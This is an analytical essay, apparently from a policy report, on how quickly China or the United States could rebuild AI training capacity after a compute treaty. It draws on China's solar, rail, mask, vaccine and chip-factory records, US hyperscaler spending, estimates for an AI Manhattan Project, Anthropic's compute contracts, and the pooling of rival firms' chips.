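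The government has since tried to repair the damage. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and a law to promote the private economy took effect that May. If the party wants companies to keep buying chips and training staff during the years of a treaty, it has to convince them that this will be profitable. Companies that expected the state to requisition their clusters could instead rent computing power in Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese county governments have no power to requisition it.

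## China's record in solar power, high-speed rail and pandemic supplies

The Chinese state has used its hold over officials, banks and companies to build several industries quickly. China became the world's largest maker of solar panels within a decade of opening its first big factory. Since 2008 it has built more high-speed rail than the rest of the world combined, and in February 2020 its factories raised mask production twelvefold in a month. Beijing directed these three efforts to very different degrees. Chinese organizations did much worse with messenger RNA vaccines and with an advanced chip factory in Wuhan. Rebuilding an AI program would involve some kinds of work that they have done well and some that they have not.

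### Solar power began with cities and foreign customers

City governments did more than Beijing to start the solar industry. In 2001 companies linked to the government of Wuxi, near Shanghai, put about $6 million into Suntech, a start-up founded by Shi Zhengrong, who had trained as a solar scientist in Australia. Officials in other cities soon wanted similar companies and offered solar manufacturers cheap land, tax breaks and help getting loans from state banks. New factories brought jobs and economic growth, and mayors whose cities grew were more likely to be promoted.

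Germany and Spain guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese companies exported nearly all the panels they made. In September 2009 the State Council tried to restrain the boom by naming polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, as an industry with too much capacity, but local governments kept backing new plants.

The export market became much less dependable between 2009 and 2013, as the financial crisis and subsidy cuts reduced European demand and the United States and then the European Union put duties on Chinese panels. Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013. Beijing responded to the weaker export market by increasing demand at home. From 2009 its Golden Sun program paid up to half the cost of solar projects connected to the grid, and in 2011 it introduced a national feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar electricity. In July 2013 the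 State Council set a target of more than 35 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2015, about five times what the country had at the end of 2012.

China installed around 0.5 GW of solar power in 2010, 11 GW in 2013, 53 GW in 2017, 217 GW in 2023 and 315 GW in 2025. Its solar manufacturing also grew, and by 2022 it had more than 80 percent of world capacity at every stage from polysilicon to finished panels, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. It had invested more than $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe.

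The IEA's *The world needs more diverse solar panel supply chains* credits Chinese industrial and innovation policies with helping to make solar power the cheapest electricity in much of the world. Beijing mainly guaranteed demand when exports faltered, while cities and companies chose the factories and competed to cut costs, so the policies did not come from one plan. Because so many cities had backed rival companies, the industry could keep growing after Suntech failed. The government had in effect backed many candidates at once, as Operation Warp Speed did deliberately with vaccines.

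### Too many solar factories

The same competition produced far more factories than demand required. World capacity to make solar cells and panels grew by about 550 GW in 2023, and the average factory ran at about half its capacity, according to pv magazine's *Global solar manufacturing sector now at 50% utilization rate, says IEA* (2024). China accounted for about 95 percent of that year's investment in factories for wafers, the thin silicon slices that become solar cells. A single plant in Inner Mongolia could meet all the solar demand of the European Union and India, according to a later IEA study reported in pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

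Solar prices collapsed, and so did manufacturers' profits. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, earned 10.75 billion yuan in 2023 and lost 8.62 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Tongwei went from a profit of 13.58 billion yuan to a loss of 7.04 billion, and it expected to lose at least 9 billion in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). By 2026 more than 90 percent of the major Chinese manufacturers were losing money. Their combined losses rose from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to almost $5.5 billion in 2025, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

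In July 2025 a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping called for an end to disorderly price cutting, and officials pressed manufacturers to produce less. Prices quickly rose in response. Xiao (2025), in *Chinese polysilicon producers see improved profits, module makers still struggling*, reports that one common grade of polysilicon cost 34,400 yuan a ton at the end of June, and that polysilicon was selling for 45,000 to 50,000 yuan by the second half of July.

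Removing the surplus has been much harder. Every province would benefit if some factories closed, but each would prefer the closures to happen elsewhere. In August 2026 polysilicon stocks reached a record 600,000 tons, enough to supply the world's wafer makers for more than six months. *54 Prozent weniger Zubau* (Hammer, 2026) reports that Chinese solar installations in the first nine months of the year were 54 percent lower than a year earlier. *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Xiao, 2026) reports that companies still blamed overcapacity for their losses in that half-year, and that JA Solar also blamed the end of an export tax rebate.

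Idle factories have some value in a mobilization. A plant running at half its capacity can nearly double its output without any construction, if it can get the materials and workers. Warp Speed's planners had to pay for spare capacity, while China got its spare capacity in solar by accident. Solar panels could supply some of the power for an AI training site, but they don't relieve a shortage of chips.

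### High-speed rail followed a central plan

The Ministry of Railways had much tighter control over high-speed rail. It planned the lines, bought the trains and ran the network until the government broke up the ministry in 2013. In 2004 the State Council approved a long-term plan for 12,000 kilometers of high-speed track by 2020. The government raised the target to 16,000 kilometers in 2008, partly to stimulate the economy during the financial crisis, and to 30,000 in 2016.

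The ministry bought its first designs abroad. When it invited bids for trains in 2004, foreign companies could compete only if they had a Chinese partner and transferred their technology to that partner. Since the ministry was the only buyer, it could play the bidders off against each other. Siemens asked too much, won nothing and returned the next year with a lower price. Under the contract with Kawasaki of Japan, three of the 60 trains arrived complete and six arrived as kits, so the Chinese partner's engineers learned to assemble the trains before they had to build the other 51.

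Standard designs made rail construction faster and cheaper. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu 2019), describes factories that cast bridge beams to a common design and crews that moved with their equipment from one line to the next. Builders knew more work would follow, because Beijing rarely changed its plans after approval, so they could spread the cost of specialized machines over several projects. Managers usually stayed until the line was finished and could earn bonuses of up to 150 percent of their basic salary for quality, safety and finishing on time.

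Each high-speed line normally had its own company, owned jointly by the national railway and the provinces along the route. The owners put up about half the money, and most of the rest came from state banks. Provinces often contributed land as their share, so the government responsible for clearing farms and houses from the route also owned part of the railway. Residents were entitled to compensation but had little chance of stopping a line in court.

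Construction of a Chinese high-speed line usually began less than a year after the main feasibility study started. Crews built the 1,318-kilometer line from Beijing to Shanghai in a little over three years, from April 2008 to June 2011. Lines designed for 350 kilometers per hour cost an average of $20.6 million per kilometer, compared with $25 million to $39 million for European lines and up to $56 million for California's planned line, according to World Bank (2014) figures for Europe and California. Lower wages explain some of the difference, but Lawrence and colleagues think standardization was a key factor.

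China opened its first fully high-speed line, which runs about 120 kilometers from Beijing to Tianjin, in August 2008. The network reached 25,162 kilometers at the end of 2017, according to Lawrence and colleagues. It grew to 37,900 kilometers in 2020 and 50,400 at the end of 2025, according to People's Daily's *High-speed rail's rapid rise rolls on* (2026). By 2020, China had more than three times the track it had planned in 2004. The planning agency wants to add about 10,000 kilometers between 2026 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

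### The Wenzhou crash and the railway's debt

On July 23, 2011, lightning damaged signaling equipment near Wenzhou. A signal that should have turned red stayed green, and a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct, killing 40 people. Government investigators blamed the signaling system's bad design, the railway ministry's failure to check the system properly before putting it into use, and poor handling of the emergency. Liu Zhijun, the minister who had pushed the network's expansion, had lost his post that February over corruption, and a court later gave him a suspended death sentence.

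After the crash, Beijing cut train speeds, ordered safety inspections and temporarily stopped approving new lines. The program continued, but the ministry lost some of the time it had saved by hurrying. The railway now tests each line in stages before it opens and runs an empty train along it every morning.

The financial cost has lasted longer. China State Railway, which took over the ministry's trains and debts, had liabilities of 6.17 trillion yuan, or about $900 billion, at the end of 2025. That total, which also covers ordinary railways, includes 2.82 trillion yuan of long-term loans and 1.59 trillion of bonds, according to a bond notice in the China Securities Journal (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the company earned a profit of 13 billion yuan on revenue of 914.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026).

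Much of the high-speed rail network cannot pay for itself. Lawrence and colleagues compared the 2016 traffic on 31 lines with what each would need to cover its costs in its first year. All 15 of the faster lines could pay for operation and maintenance, nine could also pay interest, and five could repay their loans as well. Of the 16 slower lines, only five covered operation and maintenance, and none could pay interest. But the network also benefits passengers and the wider economy in ways that ticket revenue doesn't measure. The World Bank (2019) estimated the economic return of the network as of 2015 at 8 percent a year, well above the cost of capital. The bank helped finance about 2,600 kilometers of the lines, so it has some stake in the result.

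### Masks from car factories

China made half the world's masks in 2019, but in early 2020 most of the factories were closed for the New Year holiday or short of workers. National output reached 116 million masks on February 29, twelve times the output on February 1, according to Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units* (2020). Part of that increase came from factories reopening. The South China Morning Post's *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent* reports that capacity, a better measure of new machinery, rose from 20 million to 110 million masks a day.

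Almost 3,000 companies that had never made masks began making them. A supplier of sound-absorbing material for cars worked with its customer SAIC-GM-Wuling, a carmaker part-owned by General Motors, to install 14 mask lines, and the first 200,000 masks were ready on February 9, according to the World Economic Forum's *This industry was crippled by the coronavirus* (2020). Song reports in *EV maker BYD's daily output of face masks reaches 10 million units* that BYD, which makes electric cars, took more than ten days to build its first line and was producing 10 million masks a day by late March.

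These companies had their own reasons to make masks. They needed them to reopen their factories, and the shortage forced most carmakers to find their own supply, according to TechNode's *Carmakers could solve China's face mask shortage* (2020). AFP's *As China needs virus masks, phone and diaper makers fill void* (2020) reports that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, planned to give its masks to its own workers first. The government also promised to buy surplus medical supplies that met its standards, which removed much of the risk of overproduction.

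Only 1.66 million of the masks China made on February 29, or 1.4 percent, were medical N95s, which filter much better than ordinary masks. Total output was also still well short of the 190 million masks a day that key industries needed, according to an estimate in KrASIA's *China ramps up production to over 100 million masks a day*. Quality was uneven, and in March the Netherlands recalled 600,000 Chinese masks that did not fit or filter properly. Zhou (2020), in *Companies modify production to prioritize masks, protective clothing*, reports that in early February a manager at one company making masks was already warning that it could not change its modified lines again after the epidemic and might be left with too much capacity.

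### Ten days for a hospital, three years for a vaccine

Wuhan decided on January 23, 2020, to build an emergency hospital called Huoshenshan. Architects started from the drawings of a hospital Beijing had built during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Thousands of people worked around the clock to lay a concrete base and set prefabricated rooms on it, while the state grid company connected the power. The builders handed over the 1,000-bed hospital on February 2. A second hospital, Leishenshan, with about 1,600 beds, opened six days later. Both had closed by mid-April.

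Chinese companies also developed vaccines quickly, using a method that dates from the nineteenth century. Sinopharm and Sinovac grew the virus, killed it and used it to provoke an immune response. Regulators approved the Sinopharm vaccine at the end of December 2020, and within about a year health workers had given roughly three billion doses, nearly all of them killed-virus vaccines. Two doses of these vaccines protected older people less well than two doses of the BioNTech vaccine, but a third dose closed most of the gap.

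A domestic messenger RNA vaccine took much longer. A candidate from a military research academy and two companies, Abogen and Walvax, entered human trials in June 2020, about three months after Moderna's, but Chinese regulators never approved it. They first authorized an mRNA vaccine, from the drug company CSPC, in March 2023, 27 months after the United States authorized Pfizer's and more than three months after Beijing abandoned its zero-COVID policy and let the virus spread. Chinese companies had little experience wrapping fragile RNA in tiny particles of fat, or doing so reliably in large quantities.

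Beijing made the delay worse by never approving BioNTech's vaccine for the general public on the mainland, even though the Chinese company Fosun had held rights to it since March 2020. The government's strong control over industry did not help when leaders preferred to wait for a domestic product.

### The Wuhan chip factory

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, was founded in November 2017 with plans to make 14-nanometer chips and then 7-nanometer chips, which were close to the most advanced in the world. Its founders had no experience in the industry. The Dongxihu district of Wuhan supplied land and early funding, but the private investor that owned 90 percent of the company never paid for its shares.

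In 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, whose reputation helped it attract engineers. That December it held a ceremony to welcome a lithography machine from ASML. Within weeks it had pledged the machine, reportedly still unused, as security for a bank loan of about 580 million yuan. Contractors were already suing over unpaid bills. The district admitted in July 2020 that the project was short of money, took it over in November, and in February 2021 told the remaining staff to leave. The district's figures put investment in the project at about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019.

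HSMC is an extreme case, since local officials rather than Beijing chose the company, and the founders appear to have misled them. SMIC, an experienced chipmaker with heavy state backing, was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei phones by 2023, but it needed years of practice and imported machines. The officials in Dongxihu could see a building going up and a machine arriving, but they couldn't tell from either whether the company would ever be able to make a chip.

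### Where direction has worked fastest

The fast projects used designs that somebody had already proved, relied mainly on things China could make, and consisted of many similar units:

| Project | Design | Main inputs | Repeated unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | established abroad | imported machines at first, later domestic | panel | over 80 percent of world capacity |
| High-speed rail | trains bought abroad | mostly domestic | bridge beam, train | 50,400 km in 17 years |
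| Masks | long established | mostly domestic | mask line | twelvefold rise in a month |
| Wuhan hospitals | based on a 2003 hospital | domestic | prefabricated room | about ten days |
| mRNA vaccine | new to Chinese companies | partly foreign | dose, once the process worked | approved in March 2023 |
| HSMC | new to the company | foreign machines | chip, once the process worked | no commercial output |

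Building the same design repeatedly gives crews practice, as it did in American bomber plants, and lets more of them work at the same time. Ten teams can install ten mask production lines at once, but they can't make a drug trial finish ten times sooner. Officials can also measure progress easily when the design is known. A ministry can count kilometers of track, but it has little to measure while a factory is still learning to make a new product.

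Six cases picked with their outcomes already known are weak evidence for a general rule. The point about domestic inputs also needs qualifying, because solar and rail both began with foreign technology. Foreign companies were willing to sell it, and the rail ministry could choose among them. Chinese chipmakers have no such choice, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China.

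### Do data centers fit?

Most of a data center fits the pattern. Chinese companies make the concrete, cooling equipment, switchgear and transformers, and builders already know the designs. A site for 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of 20 identical halls of 5,000 chips. The chips in each hall would draw 3.5 megawatts, not counting other equipment. One crew could pour foundations while others installed cooling and cables in the halls behind it, much as rail builders moved along a line. This would shorten the site's time in the breakout formula.

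China's record in solar power, high-speed rail and pandemic supplies is a poor guide to how fast it could produce AI chips, because they depend on lithography machines and memory that China cannot yet match. If a treaty had destroyed the installed chips, China could finish building data centers on schedule and then wait years for chips to fill them.

Competition between provinces worked well for solar panels but would be a poor way to prepare a training run. Panels from different cities are interchangeable, but a large run needs its chips in one place or on very fast links. If twenty provinces had 5,000 chips each, they would have enough chips in total but no suitable cluster. Local governments have also already left some Chinese data centers half empty. The rail program is the better model because it had one plan, one buyer and common standards.

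### Do frontier models fit?

Training a model is more like the successful cases than it may seem, because a state that breaks out of the treaty only has to match the largest run completed so far. If a Chinese laboratory had done a run of that size before the treaty, its engineers could reuse their code, data and settings, much as engineers building a second railway line can reuse what they learned on the first. If only American laboratories had done one, Chinese engineers would have to work out much of the method from published papers, as they have done successfully before.

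They would still have one long run instead of many short ones. If a fault on day 100 of the 145-day example forced the team to return to a copy of the model saved on day 80, the run would take 165 days, and officials could not shorten it by sending more workers. Moving to a different kind of chip would make such faults more likely, because engineers would have to rewrite and test software that had worked on the old chip.

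If the race continued after that first run, there would soon be no known designs left to follow. Each new model would need choices about data and methods that nobody had tested at that size, and Beijing would depend on the judgment of a few researchers, as it did with messenger RNA.

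## Private investment or federal direction in an American rebuild

China's high-speed railway had a single buyer, a government ministry. The main buyers of American data centers are private companies, which spend far more on AI than the federal government does. They might spend differently after a compute treaty, because it would have removed much of the reason to build ever larger clusters. Whether private companies or the federal government led an American rebuild would depend partly on how much private investment continued through the treaty years.

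### What companies and the government spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the largest hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centers and use them or rent them out. Their capital spending was $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. After first-quarter earnings in April 2026, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), puts the total at up to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. Amazon's share was about $220 billion.

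Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, but neither has given a figure. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.16 trillion. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, plans to increase its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

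Not all of this money pays for AI or stays in the United States, but the gap with public spending is still very wide. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent about as much every six days as Congress has appropriated for the Defense Production Act (DPA) since fiscal year 2020. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer proposed raising civilian AI research funding to at least $32 billion a year. That would be less than 5 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

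### What a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what Washington could achieve by paying for an AI project itself. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. A congressional commission on China had made a Manhattan Project for AI its top recommendation in November 2024. Berg and Ho's hypothetical project would pool private computing power and spend a share of GDP similar to that of major past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA received 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo program, equivalent to $244 billion.

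Their first estimate uses the Apollo budget for three years:

`C = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × t × 0.4 × 2`

The estimate assumes that hardware takes 80 percent of the budget. It adds up three annual purchases, with each dollar buying 30 percent more computing power than the year before. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, and a less precise number format doubles that peak. This gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would buy half as much.

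The second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend and the American share of the world's AI computing power stayed the same, companies in the United States would buy about $230 billion of hardware a year. Berg and Ho calculate that the country would end up with the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the speed assumptions from their first estimate, the total would be closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

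Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times their compute figure for Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and the run would come about two years ahead of schedule. They think pooling the existing chips would by itself bring training forward by about a year.

### Checking the power estimate

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), but that is probably much too low. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and that cooling and other losses add 10 percent. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 37.9 GW.

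Newer chips would do the same work with less electricity, and Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. To cut the power from 37.9 GW to 7.4 GW, the average chip would have to be 5.1 times as efficient as an H100. That would take almost five years at their assumed rate, and the project would have only two and a half. However, their note on power also lists a utilization of 40 percent. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, the chips would only need to be about twice as efficient, which would take about two years.

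They therefore seem to have assumed that a chip achieving 40 percent of its peak speed uses 40 percent of its full power. But a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of electricity. Without that reduction in power, the project would need about 18.5 GW, more than three times New York City's average consumption. The real figure might be somewhat lower, because servers seldom draw their full rated power.

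The difference matters for their conclusion that power would not hold the project back for some time. They point to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also suggest expanding a planned site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. By their figures, that would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. Reaching 18.5 GW would take about 10 percent of Texas's capacity or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's.

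Berg and Ho say the government could requisition electricity under the Defense Production Act, but the act no longer allows that, so officials would have to rely on priority ratings and allocations. They could also reduce the demand on each local grid by splitting the training run across several linked sites.

### The forecast against events since 2025

Private spending soon passed the sums that Berg and Ho had described as a national effort. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about three times the Apollo budget, or roughly 2.4 percent of 2025 GDP. But the government has not pooled their chips, and the companies compete for the same suppliers.

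Shortages also mean that money buys less. Mint describes soaring prices for memory chips and shortages of fiber-optic cable, power and land. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Berg and Ho had warned that a national project might raise prices and that test runs take time. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had taken more time and work than expected.

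A breakout would be much smaller than their project. The 145-day example run uses one four-hundredth of their total compute, on chips worth about $3 billion. Any of the four companies could pay for that, and so could the government if Congress agreed. The source of the money would matter more if the treaty had destroyed the chips, or if the first run began a long race.

### The case for the companies

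The companies would have a large head start over a new federal program. They already own or lease the data centers, employ the people who run them, and have places in their suppliers' queues. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, mostly for equipment, capacity and energy. An agency without such contracts would have to negotiate its own or use priority ratings to take other buyers' deliveries.

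A company's board can also approve spending without waiting for an appropriation. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and would not need a vote in Congress to start a $3 billion project. Companies can build quickly too. Berg and Ho note that Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months was considered very impressive for a similar project.

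Competition would push the companies to restart once the treaty ended. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a public prospectus for a stock market listing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will not slow development unless the whole industry does, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. Executives who think this way would resume training soon after a competitor did.

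### The case for the government

A cap on training would weaken the companies' reason to keep investing. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, Anthropic could still sell its existing models. It had more demand than it could serve, so it could use some of the chips freed from training to serve customers.

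Companies would therefore still earn revenue when the treaty started. But they buy larger clusters because they hope to sell better models, and the cap would remove that incentive. Competitors would gradually release models about as good as the best permitted one, and prices would fall. Cluster owners might keep enough chips to serve customers without replacing the rest.

Investors would also have to consider that a second treaty might follow the first. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cluster that would earn $3.5 billion a year for four years, after running costs. Without political risk, it makes a profit of $4 billion. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that a new treaty ends the income before that year's payment, expected income falls to:

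`3.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ $8.3 billion`

The company would then expect to lose about $1.7 billion. A government promise to replace the lost income would make the investment attractive again, much as Operation Warp Speed's contracts did for vaccine factories.

Secrecy is another reason for government control. Publicly traded companies report their spending every quarter. Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments out of its October prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, but it published a figure two weeks later. The government can use classified budgets, and most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was for. Secrecy would matter most to a government that wanted to cheat on the treaty while remaining a member. Even then, it could not easily hide a data center's construction or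 electricity use.

### Long contracts and how investment would decline

Companies' existing contracts give some idea of how fast investment would fall under a cap. On September 29, 2026, Reuters reported that it had seen Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and about 80 percent of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the report, which gives these amounts:

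| Partner | Expected spending | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | largely not, except after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | no, it pays regardless of use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | no, it pays regardless of use |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
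| AMD | over $20 billion | not stated |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total $413.7 billion, which accounts for the 80 percent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the public prospectus of October 26 lists seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70 percent is non-cancelable. An amended version of November 10 gives $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases (*Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, Observer, 2026). These totals cover different contracts and periods, so they do not show how much the commitments grew that autumn.

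A cap would not necessarily release Anthropic from these payments. American contract law generally excuses a party if a new law forbids it to perform, but not if the deal has only become unprofitable. If a treaty still let the chips run existing models, Anthropic would probably have to keep paying. Its suppliers could then keep building for a while, which would preserve much of what a breakout needs.

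Anthropic might not be able to pay for long, however. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, so payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If a cap froze revenue at that level, the company would be short by almost $50 billion a year, before paying its staff. Its $146.6 billion in cash and credit would cover that gap for about three years, if the banks did not withdraw the credit.

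Anthropic warns investors about this mismatch between fixed costs and revenue that depends on use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Suppliers and lenders share the risk. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price.

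If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the cap had cut the equipment's resale value to $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. After such losses, lenders would probably want a government guarantee before financing a rebuild.

Other contracts allow an earlier exit. Meta has agreed to lease its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to extend to 20 years. If it leaves early, it must make up bondholders' losses, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). A treaty still in force in 2033 could lead Meta to pay that compensation and leave.

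Investors are already uneasy without a treaty. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Companies have to cover such a gap by using their reserves, borrowing or selling shares. In a November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, as PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports. A cap would give those managers a much stronger reason to demand spending cuts.

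How much remained usable would then depend on how long the treaty lasted. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. After a two-year treaty, most of the equipment would still be usable. After ten years, companies would need new investors to pay to replace nearly all the servers.

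### Mixed forms already in use

Washington already works with AI companies in several ways that stop short of a national project. The most private is Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan for AI data centers. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to share the cost. The government contributed no money, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

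The federal government has a larger role in the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to use AI to speed up scientific research. The Energy Department provides national laboratories, scientific data and researchers, while companies supply chips and models. In December, the department announced about $320 million for the mission and agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

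The department's laboratories could also host a training run. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice could do the example run in less than 145 days, because a Blackwell chip is faster than an H100.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers and power plants. Private developers would pay for the construction, while the government would provide guarded land and could help them avoid some of the local opposition that delays private projects.

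The government contributes capital when it buys equity stakes. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The purchase therefore supports Intel without giving officials control over what the company makes.

None of these arrangements protects a company against a second treaty. Washington could provide that protection, if the treaty allowed it, by paying owners a yearly fee to keep clusters powered and staffed. Over a six-year life, 100,000 H100s lose about $500 million in value a year, so the fee for one cluster would have to cover at least that much plus the site and staff. The government could afford this, but Congress would have to keep paying while the treaty was working and the clusters seemed unnecessary.

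## Pooling rival firms' chips, model weights and teams

Besides paying each company to keep its own cluster ready for a breakout, a government could combine the chips, model weights and researchers of rival companies. With five times as many chips, the 145-day example run would take 29 days if no efficiency were lost. Pooling can therefore save at most 116 days in this example. If combining the companies took four months, one company would finish sooner by starting at once with its own chips.

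### Who has the computing power

The three best-known independent American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI calculated how many chips this could power, based on the Nvidia models OpenAI probably rented. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion and likely hourly rental prices, gave a similar result.

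| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power, and a large Amazon site |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | its Colossus data centers |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Google's split between cloud and internal use |
| Meta's AI laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | outside estimates |

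The first three add up to roughly 3.35 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running and the three companies had 21 percent of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running and their share was 28 percent. Epoch AI calls these figures tentative and concludes that all five developers together probably had less than half the world total.

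OpenAI would not need its rivals' chips for a run the size of the example. The run would use half a million chips, about 30 percent of what OpenAI had, although they would have to be close together or well connected. Pooling would matter more if a treaty had left each company with only 100,000 chips, or if the race continued and the runs grew.

Competitors already rent chips to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, renting 100,000 chips for 145 days would cost at most $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government could deal directly with those companies.

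### Why five times the chips is not five times the speed

In a large training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange the corrections they calculated, and all apply the same update so the copies stay identical. No group can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that the exchanges are so large that a badly designed system spends more time communicating than calculating.

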